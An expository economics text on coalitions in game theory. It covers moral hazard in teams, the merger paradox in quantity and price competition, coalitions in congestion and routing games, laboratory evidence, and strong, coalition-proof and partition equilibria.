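Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that no rule for sharing a team's output can make the efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium if the shares always add up to exactly the output. This holds even if the rule includes fines and sudden jumps. The theorem assumes that the team has at least two members, that each chooses his effort from a continuous range, and that the contract can refer only to total output. Output depends only on the efforts and rises smoothly with each of them, at a constant or falling rate, while the cost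 of effort rises smoothly at a constant or rising rate. Each member's payoff is his money minus his cost, and the efficient plan requires some effort from everyone.

A smooth sharing rule cannot make every member work efficiently. A member works efficiently only if he keeps the whole of the last unit he produces, so each of the n shares would have to rise by 1 when output rises by 1, but the shares together can rise only by 1. Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because it doesn't cover rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target.

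The full proof compares the efficient output with a slightly lower one. In the example, a partner who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095 in costs and lowers output from 2 to 1.9. He is deterred only if his share is at least 0.095 lower at an output of 1.9 than at 2. The same is true of the other partner's share, since output would be 1.9 whichever of them slacked. Together the shares would have to fall by at least 0.19, but they add up to output, which falls by only 0.1. Border lets the cut shrink towards zero and shows that in a team of n the shares would together have to fall by about n times the lost output.

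The difficulty arises because each member bears the cost of his own effort, which stays outside the pool. If members can pool their entire payoffs, they may not need to commit to actions at all. Suppose each player in the prisoners' dilemma has to give half of his payoff to the other. Each then gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Each player now gains 1 by cooperating whatever the other does, so the two behave like the merged player although each still chooses for himself. The same is true of two firms with no production costs that split all their profits equally, as neither gains by taking sales from the other. Holmström's team cannot pool entire payoffs because nobody can measure a colleague's effort or refund its cost.

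### Ways around the theorem

Some partnerships fall outside the theorem's conditions. Legros and Matthews (1993) found that full efficiency is typically possible if the partners have finitely many actions, and also if their efforts are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose, for example, that output is twice the smaller of the two efforts and the partners share it equally. If one partner chooses 1, the other gains one unit of income for each unit of effort up to 1, so he also chooses 1. This outcome is efficient, but a lower effort by both is also an equilibrium. Legros and Matthews also show that many other partnerships can get close to efficiency if one partner deliberately slacks with a small probability. How close they get depends on how large a fine the partners can bear.

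Holmström's remedy is to drop the requirement that the members always receive the whole output. In the example, each partner could get 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one partner works, the other is left with 1/2 by working and at most 0 by slacking. The efficient efforts are therefore an equilibrium, but so is both partners doing nothing. When output falls short of 2, someone outside the team has to take it. Economists call this outsider the budget breaker, and UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) suggests a venture capitalist for the role.

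Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains why the outsider is necessary. Without one, the partners would all want to tear up the contract and share the output as soon as it fell short. But the outsider profits when they fail. In the example, he could secretly offer partner 1 a payment of 1.2 to cut his effort to 0.9. Output would be 1.9, partner 1 would end up with about 0.8 instead of 0.5, the outsider would keep 0.7, and partner 2 would have worked for nothing. This seems to me a serious weakness, since the person who enforces the contract has the best reason to undermine it.

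Rasmusen also noticed that the theorem depends on members being risk neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at exactly its average payoff. If they dislike risk, a lottery can hurt all of them without any money leaving the team. When output falls short, the contract can fine one randomly chosen member and share the fine among the others, or fine everyone except one randomly chosen member, who takes everything. Rasmusen calls the second version a "massacre" and shows that it works if any contract that keeps the money in the team works. Either version requires members who can afford large fines or who strongly dislike risk.

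Monitoring is another remedy. *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring* (Miller 1997) shows that it can be enough for one partner to see what at least one other partner did and report it. Suppose partner 1 can watch partner 2 but not partner 3. If output falls short, partner 1 reports whether partner 2 slacked. If he says yes, partner 2 gets nothing and partner 3 gets most of the output. If he says no, partner 3 gets nothing and partner 2 gets most of it. Either way, partner 1 loses his regular share and keeps only a small payment, so he has no reason to slack and blame someone else. The efficient efforts are then an equilibrium, the partners always share the whole output, and the fines are limited. With only two partners, this fails under the usual smoothness conditions, because whatever partner 2 loses must go to partner 1, who could slack and blame partner 2.

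The partners may not even need to observe exact efforts. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that divides the whole output according to a ranking of the partners' efforts, as in a contest. A partner who works harder receives part of the extra output and has a better chance of getting the larger share. The gap between the shares can be set so that these two rewards together are worth as much as the output he adds.

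Partners who work together for a long time can instead sustain effort through the threat of lower future payoffs. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) lists two simple solutions when hidden effort is the only problem, the budget breaker and repeated play with self-enforcing bonuses. In the example, repeated play works even without bonuses. The partners share output equally and both choose an effort of 1, but if output ever falls below 2, they go back to efforts of 1/2 for good. Cooperation gives each of them 0.5 per period. A partner who slacks gets at most 0.625 once, then 0.375 in every later period. He gains 0.125 now and loses 0.125 in each later period, so he keeps working if a payoff in the next period is worth at least half as much to him as the same payoff today.

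### How people divide a coalition's earnings

When the members can commit to their actions, theory does not determine the split. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) studied which splits people consider reasonable. Their 286 decision makers at Brown University each saw up to seven games in which three recipients had earned a sum together. The decision maker knew what each pair could have earned without the third. A recipient would always have earned nothing alone. The decision maker then divided the total among the three recipients, and received the same pay whatever he chose.

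The experiment had three versions. In one, the recipients earned objects by answering quiz questions, and certain combinations of objects were worth money. In another, the recipients got the same objects by luck. The third was hypothetical and involved three musicians who could play as a duo or a trio. In one of its games, the trio could earn $900, musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 $600, and 2 and 3 $400. The core of this game contains only one division of the $900.

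| | Equal split | Shapley value | Core | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musician 1 | $300 | $400 | $500 | $373.53 |
| Musician 2 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $295.88 |
| Musician 3 | $300 | $200 | $100 | $230.59 |

De Clippel and Rozen found that the average choice consistently lay between the equal split and the Shapley value. They dropped 12 people who had divided the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable. For the other 274, a weighted average of the two divisions, with one fixed weight, accounted for over 97% of the variation in the average choices. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.368 when the recipients had taken the quiz, 0.369 when they had got their objects by luck and 0.613 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their objects therefore made almost no difference, perhaps because the decision makers did not know how hard the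 quiz was.

On average, the choices satisfied three of Shapley's four requirements fairly well, but they violated the requirement that someone who contributes nothing should get nothing. When two recipients could earn $60 by themselves and the third added nothing, the third still got $11.34 on average in the quiz version. De Clippel and Rozen prove that for games like theirs, a rule that meets the other three requirements must combine the equal split and the Shapley value with a fixed weight, which helps to explain the mixture.

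People differed widely around the average. When de Clippel and Rozen sorted the decision makers in the quiz version by weight, about 38% were closest to a pure equal split and only 5% to the pure Shapley value. Among those who divided the musicians' earnings, about 20% were closest to each.

The mixture doesn't carry over well to games in which a player can earn something alone. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, ran two online experiments with 75 and 74 participants, who divided gold among three characters in a video game. In one game, A could earn 10 alone, while B and C could earn nothing alone. B was a more useful partner for C than A was, and all three together earned 60. The Shapley value is 25 for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. Most participants who didn't split the gold equally gave A more than 20 and divided the rest roughly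 equally between B and C. In four of the other games, nobody chose the Shapley value.

Firms in a market can usually earn something alone, so this result is probably the better guide to them. It also fits their bargaining position. In the market where firm 2 has the higher cost, an equal split of the merged pair's payoff of 16 would give firm 1 only 8. Firm 1 earned 12.25 when all three firms were separate, so it could threaten to leave.

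## How the other players respond to a merger

A binding agreement lets the members of a coalition decide what they do and how they split their earnings, but how much they earn also depends on the outsiders. In the three-firm market without costs, firms 1 and 2 earn a total of 18 as separate firms but only 16 as a merged player, even though the merged player can do everything the two firms could do separately.

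### Why the pair loses

Suppose first that firm 3 keeps making 3 units after the merger. The merged player's best reply is then 4.5 units, down from the 6 that the two separate firms made together. The price rises from 3 to 4.5 and the pair earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, a gain of 2.25. With the other players' strategies held fixed, no coalition in any game can lose by merging, because the merged player can always repeat what its members did before.

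But firm 3 has no reason to stay at 3 units, since its best reply to the merged player's 4.5 is 3.75. The merged player's best reply to 3.75 is 4.125, firm 3's best reply to that is about 3.94, and both outputs converge to 4.

| | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Output of firm 3 | Price | Payoff of firms 1 and 2 | Payoff of firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
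| Firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3 does not respond | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| Firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3 responds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Firm 3's extra unit of output lowers the pair's profit by 4.25, which is more than the merger had gained. In general, the merged player can earn at most (12 − q₃)²/4 when firm 3 produces q₃, and this falls below 18 once q₃ passes about 3.51. The merger would therefore be profitable if firm 3's factory could make only 3.5 units. It would also be profitable for a while if firm 3 didn't know about it, though firm 3 would soon notice that the price was 4.5 instead of the 3 it expected.

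The merger raises the three firms' total profit by 5, from 27 to 32, because buyers pay more. Firm 3 gains more than that whole increase, since its profit rises by 7, from 9 to 16. The merging pair's profit falls from 18 to 16, because its share of the total drops from two thirds to half.

The merged player can't avoid the loss by announcing that it will keep making 6 units. If firm 3 believed the announcement and made 3, the merged player would rather make 4.5, so firm 3 has no reason to believe it. The announcement would work only if the merged player could fix its output before firm 3 chose. If it fixes an output of K, firm 3 makes (12 − K)/2, the price is also (12 − K)/2, and the merged player earns K(12 − K)/2. The best K is 6, which earns 18, so against a single outsider, moving first only lets the merged player match what the two firms earned apart.

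Wan (2015), in *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, proves a similar result for shippers who choose between two roads. A shipper who divides his freight optimally among independent agents, and bears the sum of their costs, does as well as if he could commit to his routes before everyone else. The agents must be truly independent, because a shipper who could overrule them after the others had chosen would be tempted to do so, and the others would expect it.

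### How large a coalition has to be

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, drew attention to this implication of the standard way of modelling mergers, and economists now call it the merger paradox. The general condition follows from the payoff formula for the three-firm market. With n players each earns 144/(n + 1)², so m separate firms earn 144m/(n + 1)² between them. If they merge, n − m + 1 players remain and the merged player earns 144/(n − m + 2)². The merger pays only if

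(n + 1)² > m(n − m + 2)².

The number 144 cancels, so the condition holds for any straight-line demand and any constant unit cost that all the firms share. With five firms, each of which earns 4 when they are separate, it gives these results:

| Number of firms that merge | Their total payoff apart | Their total payoff merged | Payoff of each outsider after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
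| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | none left |

Four of the five firms, or 80% of the market, just break even. To see why no smaller share will do in a market of any size, write k for the number of outsiders, so that n = m + k. Taking square roots of both sides of the condition gives m + k + 1 > √m(k + 2), which rearranges to

(√m − 1)(√m − k − 1) > 0.

The first factor is positive whenever at least two firms merge, so the merger is profitable exactly when m is greater than (k + 1)². A coalition that leaves one outsider needs more than 4 members, one that leaves two needs more than 9, and one that leaves three needs more than 16. The break-even shares are 4/5, 9/11 and 16/19, and they rise towards 100% as the number of outsiders grows. The 80% figure is only the lowest break-even share, so a merger above it can still be unprofitable, although people often quote the figure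 as if any such merger were profitable. In a market of 100 firms, at least 92 would have to merge for the merger to be profitable.

Suppose a coalition facing k outsiders could choose how many of its firms compete as independent units. With u units, it would earn 144u/(u + k + 1)² in total. This total rises with u until u = k + 1, because each extra unit takes sales from the outsiders. Beyond that point, the units mostly take sales from each other and the total falls, until at u = (k + 1)² it equals what a single unit earns. A complete merger is therefore profitable only if the coalition has more than (k + 1)² firms.

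All this assumes that the firms have equal and constant unit costs. If firm 2 pays 2 per unit, the pair gains 1.5 by merging, because the merged player closes the expensive factory. A merger can also be profitable without closing a factory or improving technology if the cost of each further unit rises with output. If making q units costs each of the three firms q², each makes 2 units and earns 8 before a merger. When firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3 raises its output only to about 2.18, because each further unit costs it more than the last, and the pair earns about 16.07 instead of 16.

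### When firms compete on price

If the firms in the three-firm market set prices instead of quantities, all the buyers would go to the cheapest seller. Undercutting would drive the price to zero even after two of the firms merged, because two sellers would remain. Only a merger of all three would be profitable. This extreme outcome depends on the goods being identical.

Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to form coalitions with Bertrand competition*, studied firms that set prices for similar but not identical goods, so that a firm with a higher price loses only some of its customers. In their model, mergers are always profitable. Suppose, for example, that there are three firms with no production costs, and that the number of units each sells equals 22 minus 3 times its own price plus the sum of the other two prices.

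| | Price of firms 1 and 2 | Price of firm 3 | Payoff of firms 1 and 2 | Payoff of firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 5.5 | 5.5 | 181.5 | 90.75 |
| Firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3 does not respond | 6.875 | 5.5 | 189.06 | 105.88 |
| Firms 1 and 2 merge, firm 3 responds | 7 | 6 | 196 | 108 |

The merged player charges more than the separate firms did because some of the customers who leave firm 1 go to its partner. The outsider gains customers and raises its own price, which sends some of them back to the merged player. The outsider's response adds 6.94 to the merged player's gain, which was already 7.56.

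In both markets the merged player competes less hard than its members did, by producing less or charging more. If it produces less, the outsider's best reply is to produce more, which lowers the price for everybody. If it charges more, the outsider's best reply is to charge more too, which helps the members. Economists call the actions strategic substitutes in the first case and strategic complements in the second. A merger can't hurt its members before the outsiders reply, so it always benefits them if the replies help. If the replies hurt, the outcome depends on how strong they are, as the example with rising costs shows.

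The outsider still earns more than either member in the price example, 108 against 98. Every firm would therefore prefer the other two to merge without it. *Incentives to form coalitions with Bertrand competition* found the same pattern, which may be a reason why profitable mergers don't happen. *Mergers and Free Riders in Spatial Markets*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, found that the pattern depends on how buyers differ. If each firm in its model charges all its buyers the same price, mergers are profitable and outsiders have little to gain from waiting for others to merge. They have nothing to gain if firms can charge each buyer a different price.

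The second result makes sense if buyers live in different places and each seller has to pay for delivery. The nearest seller then wins a buyer by charging just under what it would cost the second nearest to serve him. If two neighbouring sellers merge, they can charge more to buyers for whom they were the two nearest. An outsider's customers are still as close to the merged firm's shops as before, so the outsider's prices don't change.

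### Coalitions on congested roads

Routing games, in which players send traffic through a network and roads get slower as traffic on them increases, are closely related to quantity competition. A haulage company with many lorries is in effect a merged player that replaces many independent drivers. Unlike them, it takes into account that each lorry it sends down a road delays its other lorries there.

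A merger can help everyone. Suppose a short road takes an hour multiplied by the fraction of all drivers who use it, while a long road always takes an hour. If all drivers choose independently, they all take the short road and need an hour. If half of the drivers form a coalition that minimises its members' total time, it sends half of its members, a quarter of all drivers, down the long road. The independent drivers stay on the short road, which now takes 45 minutes, and the coalition's members need 52.5 minutes on average.

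Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proves that this pattern holds for any number of parallel roads joining one origin to one destination, provided the delay on each road rises with traffic at a constant or increasing rate. When independent drivers form coalitions, everybody's delay falls. The remaining independent drivers have shorter delays than the members of any coalition, and members of a small coalition have shorter delays on average than members of a larger one.

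The members' gain is less secure when the players who merge are already large. In an example from Wan's 2015 paper, one road costs 10 + t per unit when it carries t units, and the other costs 1 + 10t. Two small shippers have a quarter of a unit each and a large shipper has half a unit. Read backwards, from the split to the merger, the example has these costs:

| | Total cost of the two small shippers | Cost of the large shipper | Total cost |
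|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate shippers | 4.12 | 4.59 | 8.71 |
| The two small shippers merge | 4.23 | 4.23 | 8.45 |

(The paper prints 4.14 for each shipper after the merger, but the traffic it gives for that case works out at 4.23.) The merged player moves some freight to the first road, which is expensive but hardly congested, to relieve the second. The large shipper responds by moving some of his own freight from the first road to the second. As in the three-firm market, the merger helps the outsider and the players as a whole but hurts the members. With two roads and a single origin and destination, Wan shows that when a player splits into independent agents, neither the total cost nor any other player's cost falls. Merging the agents back into one player therefore never harms the outsiders.

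Merging can raise the total cost when players travel between different places. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, give an example in which the outsiders' reply completely offsets the coalition's effort. Two groups of tiny shippers, with one unit of freight per group, can use a common road that costs x per unit when it carries x units. The first group also has its own road at 1.9 per unit, and the second has one at 2.8. When every shipper chooses separately, the whole second group and 0.9 units of the first take the common road, which then costs 1.9 per unit. Everyone pays 1.9 per unit, and the total is 3.8.

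If the second group merges, it sends 0.1 units along its private road to make the common road cheaper for the other 0.9. Shippers from the first group take the freed space, because any cost below 1.9 is better than their own road. The common road still costs 1.9, and the merged player pays an extra 0.9 per unit on the freight it has moved. Its cost rises from 1.90 to 1.99 and the total from 3.80 to 3.89. It would do better to leave all its freight on the common road, but that isn't an equilibrium, because with the first group's routes fixed, it could cut its cost to 1.8975 by moving 0.05 units to its private road.

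Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proposed the price of collusion as a measure of the damage coalitions can cause. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, define it as the total delay in the worst equilibrium between coalitions, divided by the total delay when everyone travels independently. A value above 1 means that coalitions can increase total delay. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proved that this can't happen on parallel roads. Bhaskar and colleagues extended the result to series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side, provided that everyone has the same origin and destination. Cominetti and colleagues proved it for any network in which everyone has the same origin and destination and the coalitions have equal amounts of traffic.

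These results compare coalitions with independent drivers. *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games* (Huang, 2013) instead considers mergers among players who are already large. When delays are straight-line functions of traffic, such mergers never raise the total delay on networks that Huang calls well-designed, which include those Bhaskar and colleagues studied. If either condition fails, mergers can raise the total delay.

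The increase is usually moderate in the examples. In one from Cominetti and colleagues, two shippers with 2 and 3 units of freight each have their own road and share a third, and each road's cost is proportional to its traffic. If many independent drivers carry the freight, the total cost is 10, the lowest possible. If each shipper routes his own freight as one player, the total is about 10.5, because both overload the shared road without counting the delay they cause each other. The first shipper's cost falls from 4 to about 3.5, but the second's rises from 6 to about 7.

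Independent drivers always reach the lowest possible total cost when costs are proportional to traffic in this way, so any excess is due to merging. In a more elaborate network of the same kind, the total is 17% above the lowest possible. Cominetti and colleagues also prove that with straight-line costs the total never exceeds 1.5 times the lowest possible, so merging can't raise it by more than half. Their limit is looser for steeper cost functions, and their method gives no limit for polynomials of the fourth degree.

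### Mergers in the laboratory

Economists have tested the merger paradox by paying volunteers to run firms in simulated markets. The simplest experiments compare separate markets of different sizes, and prices are substantially higher with three identical sellers than with four, and with two than with three. This agrees with the theory, but no firms merge in these experiments, so they can't show how a merged player behaves.

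Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007), in *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, ran quantity-setting markets that began with three or four firms, two of which then merged. In theory, the members should lose in both cases, since a coalition needs more than four members to gain against one outsider and more than nine against two. The standard equilibrium predicted total output well. But the merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, although the equilibrium has all players producing the same amount, and as a result the mergers were not unprofitable.

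Huck and colleagues used control treatments to look for the reason, and they explain it by aspiration levels, the profits that people regard as satisfactory. Someone running a merged firm will presumably compare its profit with what the two firms used to earn together, and won't be content with the same profit as a rival that was once half the size.

In the three-firm market, a small departure from equilibrium would let the merged player keep the pair's old earnings. The merged game's only equilibrium has a total output of 8 and a price of 4, and gives the merged player 16. Suppose instead that the merged player makes 4.5 units and firm 3 makes 3.5. The total and the price are unchanged, but the merged player earns 18, exactly what the pair earned before, and firm 3 earns 14, well above its original 9. Neither is playing a best reply, but the merged player could gain only 0.06 by cutting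 its output to 4.25, and firm 3 could gain only 0.06 by raising its output to 3.75. With so little to gain by changing output, a merged player that insists on its old earnings can easily get them. The merged game therefore seems a better guide to the price after a merger than to whether the members gain from it.

Han, Kairies-Schwarz and Vomhof tested a merger in a laboratory market where three participants each ran a hospital and chose the quality of its treatment, while a regulator fixed the price. The patients were simulated, but the participants knew that their quality choices would generate money for real patients. After 15 rounds, two randomly chosen hospitals merged and competed with the third for another 15 rounds. Average quality was significantly lower after the merger than in markets that kept three competing hospitals, as one would expect if the merged hospitals stopped competing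 with each other for patients.

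## Which merged-game equilibria survive joint deviations

A merged player always carries out his own plan, but the members of a coalition may not carry out theirs. Suppose firms 1 and 2 merge in the three-firm market and make 2 units each, while firm 3 makes 4. The price is 4 and firm 1 earns 8. If firm 1 broke the agreement and made 3 units, the price would fall to 3, but it would earn 9. The prisoners' dilemma has the same problem, since the merged player makes both prisoners cooperate and each would gain 1 by defecting. The merged player's choice is not an equilibrium between separate players in either game, so the merged game describes a real coalition only if someone enforces the members' agreement.

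Other coalitions can reach the merged player's outcome just by talking. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. As separate players they have three equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average. A merged player chooses A for both. Neither member would want to break this agreement, so merging only removes the two worse equilibria.

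### Strong equilibrium

In a joint deviation, the members of one coalition change their strategies while all other players keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a stricter concept, the strong equilibrium, in which no coalition has a joint deviation that makes every member strictly better off.

If members can pay each other, a joint deviation only has to raise their total payoff, because they can share the gain. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, therefore uses a transferable-utility form of the definition, in which no coalition can raise its total payoff by a joint deviation. This form is harder to satisfy. Suppose players 1 and 2 in the A-or-B game get 1 and 5, instead of 1 each, if both choose B. Both choosing A is still a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense, because player 1 would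 lose from the joint switch to B. But the switch raises the total from 4 to 6, and player 2 could pay 2 to player 1, leaving each with 3. After the switch, neither wants to go back to A alone, so only the payment needs enforcement.

The transferable-utility form has an exact counterpart in merged games. A combination of pure strategies x is an equilibrium of every merged game, whatever the coalition structure, if and only if every coalition S satisfies

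Σ uᵢ(x) ≥ Σ uᵢ(y, x₋ₛ) for every joint strategy y of S,

where both sums run over the members of S and x₋ₛ stands for the outsiders' strategies in x.

Suppose every coalition satisfies the condition. In any coalition structure, each merged player replaces some coalition S, and his possible deviations are exactly the joint strategies y of S. None of them raises his payoff, so x is an equilibrium of the merged game. Now suppose some coalition S violates the condition. If S is merged and everyone else stays separate, the merged player can gain by switching to some joint strategy y, so x is not an equilibrium of that game.

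The condition for a coalition S does not depend on how the outsiders are grouped, because the test holds their strategies fixed no matter who chooses them. This makes the condition quicker to check, since six players have 203 merged games but only 63 coalitions. The argument also covers players who randomise separately, because a merged player who correlates his members' choices gets an average of the payoffs from pure joint deviations, which cannot exceed the best of them.

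A combination that passes the test must be a Nash equilibrium, because single players count as coalitions, and it must also maximise the total payoff of all the players. The three-firm market has no such combination. Its only Nash equilibrium has a total output of 9, while the three firms' total profit is largest at an output of 6. The market has no strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense either. At the Nash equilibrium, firms 1 and 2 could raise their total profit from 18 to 20.25 while firm 3 stays at 3 units, and they would share the gain equally by producing equal amounts.

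Capacity limits can change this. If each factory can make at most 2 units, each firm makes 2 and earns 12. A single firm would like to make more, a merged pair facing 2 units from firm 3 would like to make 5, and all three together want exactly 6. All five coalition structures therefore lead to the same outputs.

With a limit of 2.2 units, no single firm or pair wants to cut its output, but all three would gain by cutting theirs to 2. Game theorists call such an equilibrium 2-strong, meaning that it withstands deviations by coalitions of up to two players.

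### When a strong equilibrium exists

*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) shows that the games with a strong equilibrium in which players randomise form a small set in a precise mathematical sense. But a strong equilibrium in pure strategies can survive any small change in the payoffs, as both choosing A does in the original A-or-B game. The common view that strong equilibria almost never exist, which *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) repeats, is therefore too pessimistic about pure strategies.

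Nessah and Tian (2009), in *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, give conditions under which games with continuous choices have a strong Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy set must be convex, closed and bounded, and the payoffs must be continuous and concave. A further condition, coalition consistency, requires welfare weights for each coalition such that, whatever strategies the players currently use, one combination of strategies is a best reply for all the coalitions at once. A coalition's best reply is a joint strategy that maximises the weighted total of its members' payoffs while the outsiders keep their current strategies.

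The three-firm market fails this condition. When each firm makes 3 units, each firm's best reply is 3, so a single combination would have to give firms 1 and 2 a total of 6 units. But the pair's best total is 4.5, whatever their weights.

The condition can hold even when the players affect each other. Suppose player 1 chooses an effort between 1/3 and 2, and player 2 an effort between 3/4 and 2. Each unit of effort raises the other player's payoff by 1, and an effort of x lowers the player's own payoff by x². Each player on his own chooses his minimum. If the pair puts a weight of 0.6 on player 1's payoff and 0.4 on player 2's, its best joint choice is these same efforts. No joint deviation can then make both better off, so this is a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense. It is not one in the transferable-utility form, which requires equal weights. Raising player 1's effort to 1/2 would lower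 his payoff by about 0.14 and raise player 2's by about 0.17, so their total payoff would increase.

Konishi, LeBreton and Weber (1997), in *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry*, show that a finite game in which everyone has the same set of choices has a strong equilibrium in pure strategies under three assumptions. The assumptions are that a player's payoff doesn't depend on what people who choose differently do, depends on how many others make the same choice but not on who they are, and doesn't rise as that number grows. Drivers choosing between separate roads fit this description. If any one assumption fails, even a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist.

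### Coalition-proof equilibrium

A strong equilibrium must survive every joint deviation, including those that the deviators would abandon at once. In 1987 B. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed coalition-proof equilibrium for players who can talk but cannot make binding agreements. Under this concept, a joint deviation counts only if it is itself stable.

Coalition-proof equilibrium is defined recursively on the number of players. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it maximises the player's payoff. In a larger game, a combination of strategies is self-enforcing if the strategies of every smaller coalition are coalition-proof in the game its members face when everyone else's strategies are fixed. A self-enforcing combination is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no other self-enforcing combination is better for every player. Every strong equilibrium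 is coalition-proof, because a coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand fewer deviations.

A three-player game from Fligler's paper separates the two concepts. Each player chooses A or B, and the payoffs depend on how many choose B:

| Number of players choosing B | Payoff of each player choosing A | Payoff of each player choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | – | 0 |

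Each player does better by choosing A, whatever the other two do. He gets 8 instead of 1 if neither of them chooses B, 10 instead of 9 if one does, and 1 instead of 0 if both do. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the one in which all three choose A, which also gives the largest possible total, 24. It is not a strong equilibrium, because two players who switch to B together get 9 each instead of 8. But each of them could then get 10 by going back to A, so the deviation is not self-enforcing and the equilibrium is coalition-proof.

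If players 1 and 2 merge, the merged player chooses B for both and gets 18, while player 3's best reply is A, which gives him 1. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium when the players are all separate and when they are all merged, but not when two of them merge, so checking only the first two cases is not enough.

The three-firm market also has a coalition-proof equilibrium, in which each firm makes 3 units. If firm 3 makes 3 units, the other two are in equilibrium only when each also makes 3, so no agreement between them to produce less is self-enforcing. No agreement among all three to produce less is self-enforcing either.

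*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses a related concept, the semi-strong equilibrium, in which no group can deviate so that every member gains and no single member wants to change his strategy again. This is stricter than coalition-proofness, because a joint deviation can break the equilibrium even if two of the deviators might together betray a third.

A game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that this can happen even if a shared random device recommends strategies to the players, who must decide whether to follow the recommendations before seeing them.

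### When only the existing coalitions can deviate

Both concepts cover every coalition, even those that would never form. Feldman and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games*, fix one coalition structure and allow joint deviations only by the coalitions in it. An outcome that withstands these deviations is a partition equilibrium. The members cannot pay each other, and a coalition deviates if some member gains and none loses. Ray and Vohra use the same condition for coalitions without payments.

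A partition equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. If the two prisoners form one coalition, the outcome where Row cooperates and Column defects is a partition equilibrium, because any change would lower Column's payoff of 4. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because Row gets 0 and would gain by defecting. A merged player would not choose this outcome, because its total payoff of 4 is not the highest available.

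In a resource selection game, each player chooses one resource, such as a server, and his cost depends on how many players choose the same one. Suppose three players choose between two servers, and a player's cost is the number of players on his server. If players 1 and 2 share a server, player 1 can move to player 3's server without raising his own cost, and player 2's cost falls from 2 to 1. At least two players always share a server, so some pair can always make such a move, and no outcome is stable against every coalition. But if the only coalitions are {1, 2} and {3}, there is a partition equilibrium in which players 1 and 3 share a server. Players 1 and 2 then have costs of 2 and 1, and no joint move helps one of them without hurting the other.

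Feldman and Tennenholtz proved that a partition equilibrium exists for every coalition structure if the resources are identical and costs strictly increase with the number of users. They also proved it for any two resources with strictly increasing costs. Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate (2013), in *Partition equilibrium always exists in resource selection games*, extended the result to any number of different resources.

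Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, studied games with identical resources, where some players may lack access to some resources. They proved that these games always have an outcome that is a partition equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium and efficient for all the players together. Such an outcome may not exist when the resources have as few as three different cost functions, even if every player has access to every resource.

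Payments within a coalition can destroy these equilibria. *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, 2011) replaces each coalition with a merged player. In the paper's example, four players, three of them in a coalition, choose between two identical resources. A resource costs each of its users 0 if one player uses it, 12 if two do and 16 if three do.

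With two players on each resource, everyone pays 12. The three-member coalition could instead place two members with the outsider and leave the third alone, at costs of 16, 16 and 0. Without payments between members, the two who would pay 16 would refuse. A merged player would make the move, because its total cost falls from 36 to 32. The outsider would then switch to the other resource, where he pays 12 instead of 16, and the merged player would rearrange its members again. The merged game therefore has no pure equilibrium, although Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky prove that one always exists if no coalition has more than two members.

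Repeating the game can have the same effect as payments between members. If the same four players play three rounds, the coalition's members can take turns being alone. Each member's total cost is then 0 + 16 + 16 = 32 instead of 36, so the coalition deviates and the partition equilibrium no longer holds. For repeated games, Feldman and Tennenholtz use a weaker equilibrium concept, which rules out only deviations that benefit every member of the coalition. They show that repeated resource selection games always have an equilibrium of this kind if every coalition has at most two members, or if every coalition has at least two.

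*Coalitional Nash Equilibria* (Laraki, 2014) allows any list of permitted coalitions, which may overlap. A list of only single players gives Nash equilibrium, and a list of every coalition gives strong equilibrium. An intermediate list suits a parliament in which the far left and the far right would never coordinate. Laraki proves that an equilibrium exists under a condition that combines quasi-concavity with a requirement related to balancedness. Gavan has a simpler existence result for overlapping coalitions that deviate only if every member gains. It applies, for example, if one player belongs to all the coalitions and his payoff is continuous and quasi-concave in the actions of all their members.

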